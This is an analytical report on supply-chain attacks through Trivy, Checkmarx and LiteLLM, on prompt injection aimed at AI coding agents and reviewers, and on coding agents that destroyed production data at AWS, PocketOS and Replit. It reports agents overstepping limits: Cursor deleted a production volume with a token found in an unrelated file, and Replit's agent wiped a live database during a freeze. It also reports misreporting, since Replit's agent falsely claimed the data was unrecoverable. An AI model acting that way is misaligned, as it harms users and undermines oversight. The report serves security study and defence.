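At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers used the aqua-bot account to move 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, an action that installs the scanner. They also started Trivy's release workflow, which published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The malicious code searched the runner for secrets and then let the scan run normally, so maintainers saw the results they expected.

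Aqua's own list of affected components shows that trivy-action served malicious code until about 05:40 UTC, so the containment time in the company's timeline, about 20:38 the previous evening, is too early. The attackers had also made the response harder. Proulx reports that they deleted the public discussion of the February attack, and that 47 accounts posted filler comments on the replacement discussion within 12 seconds.

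On March 22, after Aqua had tried twice to shut them out, the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy as Docker images (ready-to-run software packages) and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. A Trivy maintainer, itaysk (2026), later announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that the project had reset every credential, and apologized for failing to protect its supply chain.

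### How a moved tag changes somebody else's build

Suppose a small project scans its code with trivy-action, and its workflow file specifies version 0.34.2. That version number is a tag, a label that Aqua has attached to one commit in its repository. On the morning of March 19, the tag points to commit A, which Aqua released. That evening, the attackers move the tag to a malicious commit, B.

At 19:00 UTC, a programmer on the small project merges a spelling correction, which starts a pipeline run. The runner looks up the tag, downloads B and executes it with access to the job's secrets. Nobody on the project changed the workflow file, so its history shows only the spelling correction, and a reviewer would see no sign of B there.

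If the workflow file had named commit A by its full identifier, the runner would have downloaded A. Git, the system that stores the code's history, calculates the identifier from the commit's contents, so an attacker can't change the code and keep the identifier. This is why Aqua advises projects to pin actions to commits, and the vulnerability record includes the same advice.

GitHub also lets projects make releases "immutable", which should stop anyone from moving their tags. Aqua had turned this on for trivy-action in early March, according to Robert, but it didn't protect the older tags. Only version 0.35.0 was unaffected, and Aqua gives two explanations: the new setting protected it, and its tag already pointed to the commit the attackers had based their malicious versions on. After the attack, GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers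 made those releases immutable after changing them, which would have locked the malicious code in place.

Security guides recommend pinning a component to an exact commit, which keeps its code from changing, but that code may already be malicious. In Trivy's release workflow, the attackers pinned GitHub's code-fetching component to a commit forged under a well-known developer's name. Maintainers therefore have to check that a commit belongs to an official release before pinning to it.

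A pinned action can also download other software or call another action by tag. A project that pinned trivy-action but configured it to install the newest scanner could still have received version 0.69.4.

The malicious version of Trivy never reached Aqua's commercial products, because Aqua builds them on separate systems and adds new open-source versions of Trivy only after a delay and a security review.

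### The spread to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Checkmarx, another security company, makes KICS, a scanner for the files that describe how to set up servers and cloud services. Aqua mistakenly calls KICS an Aqua product in its account. LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects applications to more than 100 AI models. Checkmarx and the LiteLLM project have each published an account of what happened.

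| Date (UTC) | What the attackers published | The affected company's account of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Malicious Trivy 0.69.4, trivy-action and setup-trivy | Credentials still valid after the February theft |
| March 22 | Two malicious Trivy Docker images | Attackers regained access after the first containment |
| March 23 | Two malicious Checkmarx editor extensions and altered versions of two Checkmarx actions | Credentials stolen through Trivy |
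| March 24 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Probably Trivy, used in a security scan |

Checkmarx's timeline (2026) traces the March 23 attack directly to credentials stolen through Trivy. The malicious extensions appeared on OpenVSX at about 02:53 UTC, according to an earlier Checkmarx update (2026). Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that the attackers hijacked 35 tags of the KICS action between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC. The action was taken down shortly after a user reported the problem. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers had also altered all 91 tags of the second action.

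Checkmarx then had problems similar to Aqua's. On March 30, attackers used credentials from the earlier March attack to copy data from its GitHub repositories. On April 22, they used cached credentials to publish a malicious KICS Docker image, altered extensions, and another altered action. A malicious Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a separate pipeline system, followed on May 9.

The LiteLLM team is more cautious about the cause, writing in its *Security Update* (2026) that "we believe" the compromise came from Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline used for security scanning. The malicious LiteLLM versions appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, five days after the attack on Trivy, which fits this explanation. If the team is right, the scanning workflow gave access to a credential that could publish LiteLLM, even though scanning does not require publishing access.

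PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because its build pinned its dependencies. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that its team had checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering in the older ones.

The vulnerability record also lists a Python package from the communications company Telnyx but doesn't explain how the attack reached it. In *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, Otto (2026) names the European Commission and GitHub among the downstream victims. The GitHub breach probably came at a later stage of the attackers' campaign. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) connects that breach to a compromised editor extension that a GitHub developer installed, and dates the attackers' claim of responsibility to May.

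Most projects that used Trivy probably lost little. StepSecurity found compromised runs in 45 of 767 public repositories, and only five of these exposed secrets that the project had added itself, according to a summary on daily.dev. The summary doesn't include how StepSecurity chose the repositories, so the share may be different in other repositories. But the attackers could reach many more users through just a few pipelines with valuable credentials.

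Even unaffected projects had work to do. The Apache Software Foundation reports in *Trivy Security Incident* that only a few of its projects used the Trivy action, but it disabled a whole category of outside actions during its investigation and warned that builds might fail as a result.

A project can be exposed in this way without any mistake in its own code. It can reduce the damage by running outside actions in jobs without publishing credentials. LiteLLM's scan would then still have run the malicious code, but the attackers would have found it harder to publish anything in LiteLLM's name.

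### What hackerbot-claw did

No published account names a coding agent as the author of Trivy's flawed workflow, although, as at Snowflake, that doesn't rule one out.

An attacking agent may have played a larger part. An account called hackerbot-claw, created on GitHub on February 20, 2026, described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that in late February and early March the account tried to exploit workflows in at least seven repositories, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog (2026) confirms finding malicious issues and pull requests from the account in two of its own public repositories.

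Sharma's article gives three different totals for the attacker's successes: at least four targets, at least six, and five out of seven. His case-by-case results are more useful. The attacker ran code in three projects, including Trivy, and probably in two more. One attempt partly worked, and one failed.

Sharma originally attributed the theft of Aqua's token to hackerbot-claw. Trivy's maintainers later described audit logs that point to the MegaGame10418 pull request, which came about 27 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request to Trivy. A maintainer concluded from the logs that the two accounts were "likely the same attacker." Even if that is right, it is unclear whether an AI system or a person carried out the theft.

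MegaGame10418 had also attacked a New Relic test repository on January 27, as had two other accounts. The account that planted instructions for Cline's agent that day had just tested a New Relic repository too. The same people may have been involved, or several attackers may just have practiced on the same target.

Nineteen minutes after its workflow run at Trivy, hackerbot-claw left a message in the repository claiming to have revoked the stolen token. The claim may be true. Khan found that jobs using aqua-bot's token began failing a little over two hours later, which Proulx takes as a sign that Aqua had replaced it. Either way, the attackers probably had another token, because someone used a compromised one to delete Trivy's releases about 20 hours after the message.

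The evidence does not fully support Robert's claim that an autonomous AI bot, not a human, carried out the attack, since the claim of autonomy comes mostly from the attacking account's own profile. BoostSecurity also reports that the attacker found targets using OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed. An agent could well have searched for vulnerable workflows and adapted the attacks, but a person may have chosen the targets or stepped in at important moments. BoostSecurity's ordinary scanner had detected the flaw at Trivy three months earlier, so finding it did not require advanced AI.

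The role of AI is even less clear in the March 19 attack. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a cybercrime group. Aqua considers that attribution plausible but says the name could be a false lead. Otto also attributes the February theft to TeamPCP. Nobody has shown that the group operated hackerbot-claw, or that an AI agent moved the tags.

### AI agents as targets

In February, the attackers also published two malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension on OpenVSX. These versions tried to make five AI tools on the user's computer, including Claude and Gemini, search for credentials and send them out. Robert, summarizing an analysis by the security company Socket, says the exposure lasted about 34 hours. Nobody has published the number of installations, and there is no public sign of the repository that the second version was supposed to create for the stolen data.

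Hackerbot-claw also sent a project called ambient-code two pull requests with planted instructions for the project's AI reviewer, which ran on Claude. The reviewer recognized both attempts, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to merge.

Sharma calls this the only defense that held in the campaign. But he also explains that the project had limited the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests, so it could not have changed the code even if it had followed the instructions. The limit matters more than the refusal, because Claude readily obeyed in Khan's tests of Cline's workflow.

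### Estimates of the damage and the arrests

Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's campaign enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. They also estimate that it may have compromised more than 1,000 organizations. These figures cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how much the attackers took through Trivy alone.

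A figure of 500,000 was already circulating in March. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reported then that the technology news site BleepingComputer could not verify it. The police may have confirmed the number independently or started from the same claim.

Two security companies have estimated the damage from the LiteLLM attack. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock examined an archive of 433,909 files. The archive included 118,829 sets of data copied from pipeline runners, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 pipelines.

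CloudSEK's number of pipelines is so close to Hudson Rock's number of files that it may be a count of files, and one pipeline can produce many files. The figures of roughly 2,500 are more believable, though one organization can own several domains. None of these totals measures how many credentials still worked.

On August 26, 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them, including unauthorized modification of data. The Australian Federal Police and the FBI took part in the investigation, and police have not ruled out further arrests.

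The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP is a loose community of skilled people rather than a structured gang. The group had also published its malware, so people outside it have the tools, and in May it offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack using them.

In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time the malicious versions also reached Docker users. The attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

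## Amazon, PocketOS and Replit: production damage without an attacker

A coding agent can also damage production with no attacker involved. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system in mid-December 2025, and a customer-facing service failed for 13 hours. Amazon confirms the outage but attributes it to an engineer's access settings, not AI. A few weeks after the report, Amazon's shopping site had a run of outages that journalists also linked to AI tools.

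Two smaller cases are less disputed. Agents deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a small software company, and of an investor building an app on Replit, a platform for making software with AI.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The AWS service that failed was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter, according to the technology news site GeekWire. They said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", presumably the resources that Cost Explorer ran on.

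Amazon replied that the outage affected only this service, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to GeekWire, the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not dispute the 13-hour figure or give its own. The outage was long, but few customers need spending reports urgently.

According to The Stack, another technology news site, the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a task. Kiro apparently worked under the engineer's role, so it could do anything that role allowed.

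PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless the user changes this setting. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". If both statements are accurate, somebody had probably turned off the authorization requests or given Kiro permission in advance.

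The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. It is also unclear whether the peer reviews each change or only approves an engineer's access at the start of a task. A colleague who only approves access would not see a deletion that an agent chooses an hour later.

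### What would separate user error from agent autonomy

Gizmodo reports that Amazon described the outage as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same access role.

Amazon is right that the role mattered, because narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, whoever attempted it. But an engineer with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair, or asked a colleague before deleting something that customers were using. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times were criticizing the decision to let an agent make that choice alone. Amazon may be correct about why the deletion was possible, and the employees about why it happened.

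Three kinds of evidence would help to divide the responsibility:

- The log of the Kiro session would show what the engineer asked for and whether anyone saw the deletion coming. If the engineer approved a clearly described deletion, "user error" is a fair name for it. If Kiro got a vague request for a repair and deleted the environment without asking, the agent's autonomy was a large part of the cause.
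- AWS's own repair instructions would show whether deleting and recreating the environment was standard practice. If it was, a person might well have done the same.
- Records of the role's earlier use would show how often engineers had done similar work with the same excessive permissions and caused no outage.

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the claims of anonymous employees against those of Amazon, which sells Kiro. The permissions error is well established because Amazon admits it. Kiro probably also chose to delete the environment, since Amazon disputes the blame but does not deny that the agent did this. These facts do not justify the conclusion that the cause was "not AI".

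AWS itself now lets customers set different permissions for human and agent actions, according to *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), RedMonk's interview with an AWS product manager. An administrator should be able to let an engineer delete an environment but refuse the same request from an agent working for that engineer. Customers would want these settings much less if it made no difference whether the engineer or the agent was using the role.

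### Which March outages Amazon ties to AI tools

The largest of the retail outages began at about 2:00 PM Eastern time on March 5, 2026. Shoppers could not check out, saw prices fluctuate and lost access to their order histories. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages, peaked at about 22,000 and fell below 650 by 8:16 PM. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment".

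It was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Amazon discussed them at a meeting on March 10. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for the meeting that the Financial Times saw. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other systems or customers. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times compared two versions of the note and reported that somebody had deleted that phrase before the meeting.

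Amazon says that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's reply doesn't identify the incident, so it's unclear whether it was the six-hour outage of March 5. The public evidence doesn't establish that a coding agent caused that outage.

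The briefing note and Amazon's reply conflict less than news coverage suggests. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply addressed outages from about one week, so AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several earlier incidents and only one of the recent ones. Amazon has not published a count for the longer period.

Amazon is less convincing when it calls the cause of the single AI-related incident "unrelated to AI". It argues that its systems let an engineering team's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. That explains the size of the outage, but by Amazon's own account the mistake began with wrong advice from an AI tool. Last Week in AWS, a site that comments on Amazon's cloud business, mocks the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. The old wiki page was also partly to blame. An engineer reading the page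 directly might have made the same mistake, but would have had a better chance of noticing that it was out of date.

Tighter permissions for the AI tool would not have prevented this incident, because the engineer made the change. The approach used by the team that runs Kiro's own servers might have helped. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9 percent of its tool calls, and the team can gate the rest. In one example, the agent had a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the engineer on duty decided how to respond.

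Read-only access would have stopped a deletion like the one in December, but a read-only agent can still give bad advice. The Kiro team's agent links every claim to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence before acting. It also corrects documentation that has misled it, so it could have fixed the wiki page if someone had first noticed the error.

### Friction for critical systems, whoever wrote the change

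Ars Technica reported in a headline that Amazon would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

Other reports describe broader measures. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the store. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, drawing on internal documents, reports that a temporary program covers about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments.

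According to these reports, the measures depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped with the change. If so, Amazon could have added approvals for critical systems and still be right that it added none specifically for AI users.

A rule of this kind is also easier to enforce, because everyone at Amazon can know whether a change affects payments. Whether AI helped with a change is harder to establish. At Snowflake, two large companies with access to the commit history could not agree on whether AI had helped with a few lines of code. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but types the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted.

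### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. According to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, which draws on public posts by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the production database.

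The agent had found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also had tokens limited to one project or environment. He admits that the token creation process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave too much access. If the token had covered only staging, Railway should have rejected the request.

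When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing projects, Railway kept it for 48 hours so users could restore it. Railway immediately erased volumes deleted through its API, the interface that programs use. The deletion also removed PocketOS's ordinary backups, although Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable.

PocketOS had to work from a backup that was three months old. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups about two days after the deletion. The restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, so PocketOS had spent most of those two days waiting for help.

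When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also cited a standing instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. Computing concludes that Cursor ignored several safeguards, but an instruction is a weak safeguard because it works only if the agent follows it. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an angry question.

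Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, and many people on X blamed PocketOS. All of them had a point, but Railway was best placed to fix its part for every customer at once, and it did so within days. Its 48-hour delay now also covers deletions through the API and deletions of backups.

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example through a text message or email. This would be safer against an agent acting alone. But Abdelwahab notes that pipelines and deployment scripts have long relied on the API doing what they request, and they would stall if a person had to confirm each deletion. A delay lets them continue, but it protects the data only if somebody notices the mistake within two days.

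The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards apply when a volume is deleted. An agent with a database password could still empty the database without triggering the new delay.

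### Replit: one database for testing and live data

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. He had been working with the agent for nine days on a web app that held executives' contact details. Both the app and its database were on Replit, according to a press interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Replit's agent already had access to live data, unlike Cursor at PocketOS, which had to find a token before it could do any harm. Until then, Replit apps had used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit announcement reproduced by PulseAugur. An agent that could change test records could therefore also change or delete real ones, and its changes took effect without a release.

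Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. A company can enforce a freeze by configuring its pipeline to block releases. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had the access it needed to make changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the platform had backups that users could restore with one click. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. After a failure like this, people should check the backups themselves or ask the hosting company rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

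Masad apologized, offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit improved its restore function and added a planning mode, in which the user can discuss changes without the agent making them. More importantly, it gave each app separate databases for development and production, first in a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

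According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database in almost every case, while the published app uses the production database. This separation protects live data better than a freeze or a planning mode because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction or the user choosing the right mode.

### Why a release gate could not stop these deletions

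Requiring passing tests, two reviewers and a manager's approval for every release would not have stopped Cursor from deleting PocketOS's database. The agent sent its request straight to Railway, which checked only whether the token was valid. The deletion involved no commit, pull request or release, so those requirements would not have applied.

A release gate protects only changes that travel through the release pipeline, and the cases differ in how clearly an agent went around it.

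| Case | How the change reached production | Known effect | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent worked on the live database | Deleted data, later recovered | Separate databases |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Kiro reportedly used an engineer's overly broad role | 13 hours, one service in one region | Peer review for production access |
| Amazon's AI-related retail incident, March 2026 | An engineer followed an AI tool's advice | Amazon has not identified the outage | Updated internal guidance |
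| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent used a token for the whole hosting account | Data missing for about two days, then recovered | 48-hour delay for deletions through the API |

Public accounts of the Cost Explorer outage don't show whether Kiro's changes went through a pipeline. AWS responded with a rule about production access, which suggests the changes didn't go through one. The March 5 retail outage did involve a deployment, so a stricter release gate might have prevented it.

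The simplest way to protect production from an agent with direct access is to remove that access. A team can keep production credentials away from where the agent works and give it a separate development account, which Greenamyre recommends in the RedMonk interview as a safe place for agents to work alone. Anthropic's advice to use a separate credential for each environment has the same purpose. But Cursor found a production token while working in staging, so a team also has to search every file the agent can read for old credentials.

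Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that leaves no token on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. This limit on projects is a more dependable protection than the service's fixed set of tools. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong part of a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

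Some agents need access to production, for example to diagnose an outage. The production system itself must then require approval for dangerous actions, through a channel the agent can't use. One of Crane's suggestions, making the user type the volume's name, would not be enough because an agent can type it too. A message to a person's phone would work, as long as the agent can't read or answer it.

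A team may still overlook a credential, as PocketOS did. Delayed deletion and backups that the same credential can't erase can limit the damage even when nobody knew the agent had access.

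## How common the conditions behind these cases are

The Nx, Cline and PocketOS cases became public because something went wrong, so a maintainer can't use them to estimate how likely the same failure is in another project. That estimate requires counts across many projects, including those where nothing happened. Four studies from 2026 provide such counts for public repositories on GitHub, and security companies have counted the repositories that attackers reached in several large campaigns.

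### How often agents edit pipelines

Agents rarely edit pipeline configuration. In Ghaleb's data, such edits made up about 1.1 percent of file changes but appeared in about 7 percent of pull requests. The pull request share matters more to a reviewer, because one bad line in one file can cause a problem.

The 7 percent figure is also more reliable, because it is based on 33,580 pull requests of every kind. The 1.1 percent is a share of 711,923 file changes, which Ghaleb describes as coming from 8,031 pull requests in which agents changed YAML files. If that description is exact, the count leaves out pull requests without any YAML changes, and the share across all of the agents' work is below 1.1 percent.

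An average also describes few projects well, because ten projects accounted for about a third of all the YAML changes, while the median project had three changes.

Maintainers merged pull requests with pipeline changes slightly less often than others (67.77 against 71.80 percent). The results for individual agents cast doubt on Ghaleb's interpretation that this is a sign of slightly closer scrutiny. Maintainers merged pipeline changes far more often than other work from Copilot (58.67 against 40.92 percent) and from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer (63.37 against 52.52 percent). Claude Code's two rates were about the same. Only Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had lower merge rates for pipeline changes, and Cursor's difference could be due to chance.

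The lower overall merge rate for pipeline changes probably comes from the mix of agents. Maintainers merged Codex's work most often, and Codex had the lowest share of YAML changes, so it probably raised the average merge rate more for ordinary pull requests than for pipeline changes. The study is therefore weak evidence that people review an agent's workflow edits more closely than its other code.

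### Why two studies rank the same agents differently

*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses the same public collection of agents' pull requests as Ghaleb's study. Both studies measured how often pipeline runs succeeded, but their results were very different. Codex had the highest success rate in one study and the lowest in the other.

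| Agent | Ghaleb: pipeline configuration changed | Ghaleb: not changed | Shah and colleagues: all runs | Runs in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 78.4% | 72.4% | 64.9% | 37 |
| Codex | 64.0% | 64.1% | 94.4% | 180 |
| Copilot | 74.8% | 68.8% | 93.3% | 14,179 |
| Cursor | 83.1% | 79.1% | 72.4% | 3,031 |
| Devin | 83.2% | 81.3% | 77.4% | 43,852 |

The two studies selected their runs differently. Shah and colleagues started with 208,843 runs and kept the 71,241 that came from pull requests the agents made. They then dropped every run that neither succeeded nor failed, which left 61,837. Ghaleb used 99,930 completed runs and apparently kept the canceled ones, which lower the success rate.

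The sample for Claude is too small to rank it against the other agents. Of its 37 runs, 24 succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 78 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because one faulty pull request can cause several failed runs in a row. Shah and colleagues tell developers that Claude and Cursor cause failures more often than Copilot and Codex, but the claim about Claude is based on only 13 failed runs.

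The gap for Codex is too large to be chance (170 successes in 180 runs, against 64 percent) and probably comes from how Shah and colleagues selected runs. Codex made 41 percent of the file changes in Ghaleb's data but accounts for only 0.3 percent of the runs they kept. Agents often work under a programmer's own account, and a filter that keeps only runs started by an agent would then discard most of their work. The few Codex runs that remain may come from projects with an unusual setup.

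Copilot's gap of about 20 points is harder to explain, because its sample is large in the second study too. Canceled runs may account for part of it. Both teams published their data, so someone could check this by matching the runs.

Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.34). They suggest that more agent activity may make pipelines less reliable. But Devin produced 72 percent of the runs and failed more often than Copilot, so repositories that relied heavily on Devin could produce this correlation by themselves, as could large projects with complicated pipelines.

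Neither study included pull requests by people, so neither can show whether agents break builds more often than programmers do. The pull requests are also from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger agents have since replaced the ones that wrote them.

### Why a successful run can still be unsafe

A pipeline run normally succeeds if its steps finish without an error. Nx's title check worked as intended on ordinary titles, even though it was dangerous the whole time. A test would have caught the problem only if it used a title containing a command, and a programmer who thought of that would probably have written the workflow differently.

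Success rates may even be higher for unsafe workflows, because a job fails when its token has too few permissions but not when it has too many. An agent told to repair a failing workflow can therefore raise its success rate by giving the token more access than the job needs. Neither study measured how often this happens.

Shah and colleagues sorted the failures by the purpose of the pull request. Work on pipelines accounted for 3.42 percent of failures, and bug fixes for 17.57 percent. Agents open few pull requests for pipeline work, so the low share doesn't mean that pipeline changes seldom fail.

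None of the four studies tested whether agents write less safe workflows than people do. Researchers would have to read the workflows to find out, for example by checking edits by agents and by people in the same projects for known flaws, such as pasted titles and unnecessary write access, and comparing the rates.

### How many projects run agents in their pipelines

The Cline attack required an agent that ran inside the pipeline. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) looked for such agents in 196,938 repositories, each with at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year. In early October 2026, they searched the history of the workflow files on each repository's default branch for signs of 12 named agents.

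They found agents in 6,345 repositories, or about 3.2 percent, and 4,598 of these still had an agent workflow at the time of the search. The share was 7.9 percent among repositories less than a year old and 2.6 percent among older ones, so the practice will probably spread as new projects start. However, the researchers estimate that 44 percent of the repositories that adopt agent workflows no longer have one a year later, though this may include projects that moved their agent into a shared workflow elsewhere.

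Counts of repositories that use GitHub Agentic Workflows depend heavily on which repositories the researchers included. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 506. Khelifi and colleagues, who set no minimum repository size when they searched GitHub, found 1,528. Small projects may use agents differently from large ones, and neither count is strong evidence about private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

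The search was fairly accurate within its own sample. Two of the researchers checked 576 of the matches by hand and confirmed 96.1 percent of those based on a dedicated action (a ready-made component that runs an agent, like the one Cline used) and 81.9 percent of those based on a shell command. They also read 200 workflows that the search had not matched but that contained words such as "agent", and found that 11 of them did run an agent.

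Projects increasingly call agents by shell command or use GitHub Agentic Workflows instead of the vendors' dedicated actions. Those actions accounted for 73.9 percent of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 but 42.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A company that looks only for these actions when it lists its agents will miss more than half of the new workflows.

### Which safeguards the workflow files declare

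The repositories had 9,265 agent workflows at their latest commit. Most were for reviewing pull requests (38.4 percent) or sorting issues (34.4 percent), and 5.7 percent were for writing code. Agents in pipelines therefore mostly do work that exposes them to text written by strangers.

Of the workflows that start from an issue or a comment, 85 percent restrict who can start them. Cline's agent had no such restriction, which was unusual, at least by the standards of October 2026. Some projects may have added their restrictions after reading about Cline.

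Other safeguards were much rarer. Of these workflows, 19 percent declared the job token's permissions, and projects pinned 24 percent of the dedicated actions to an exact commit.

The 81 percent of files that don't declare permissions use the repository's default, which may be limited, so they don't necessarily give their tokens too much power. The 19 percent that do declare permissions may declare too many. But a declaration at least lets a reviewer see the token's permissions in the file, which nobody could do at Nx.

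The pinning figure is easier to interpret, because the 76 percent of dedicated actions that were not pinned were open to the kind of change that attackers made to Trivy's.

The most important count is of agent workflows that use the risky `pull_request_target` trigger. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 of them. Only 55 percent restrict who can trigger them, which leaves about 147 without a visible restriction. GitHub was due to start blocking this trigger by default two months after the count, so fewer of these workflows may still run.

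All these figures describe declarations in workflow files, and the researchers did not observe any runs. A file may declare an agent that never runs, for example because nobody stored the key it needs. The action may also restrict by default who can start the agent, even if the file doesn't mention it.

The error can also go the other way, because a program that only reads files could easily count a broken condition like Snowflake's as a restriction. Even a working condition limits who can start the agent but not whose text it reads.

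Only 2.7 percent of 1,120 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows explicitly configure a sandbox to isolate the agent, but most don't need to, because GitHub's system already runs the agent in a container by default.

### How often instructions mention prompt injection

Khelifi and colleagues labeled the instructions that projects give their agents in a sample of 288 files, drawn from 1,248 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows in 276 repositories. Only 27 files (9.4 percent) addressed prompt injection, for example by specifying whose instructions the agent may follow, while 38.2 percent limited the agent's time, retries or spending.

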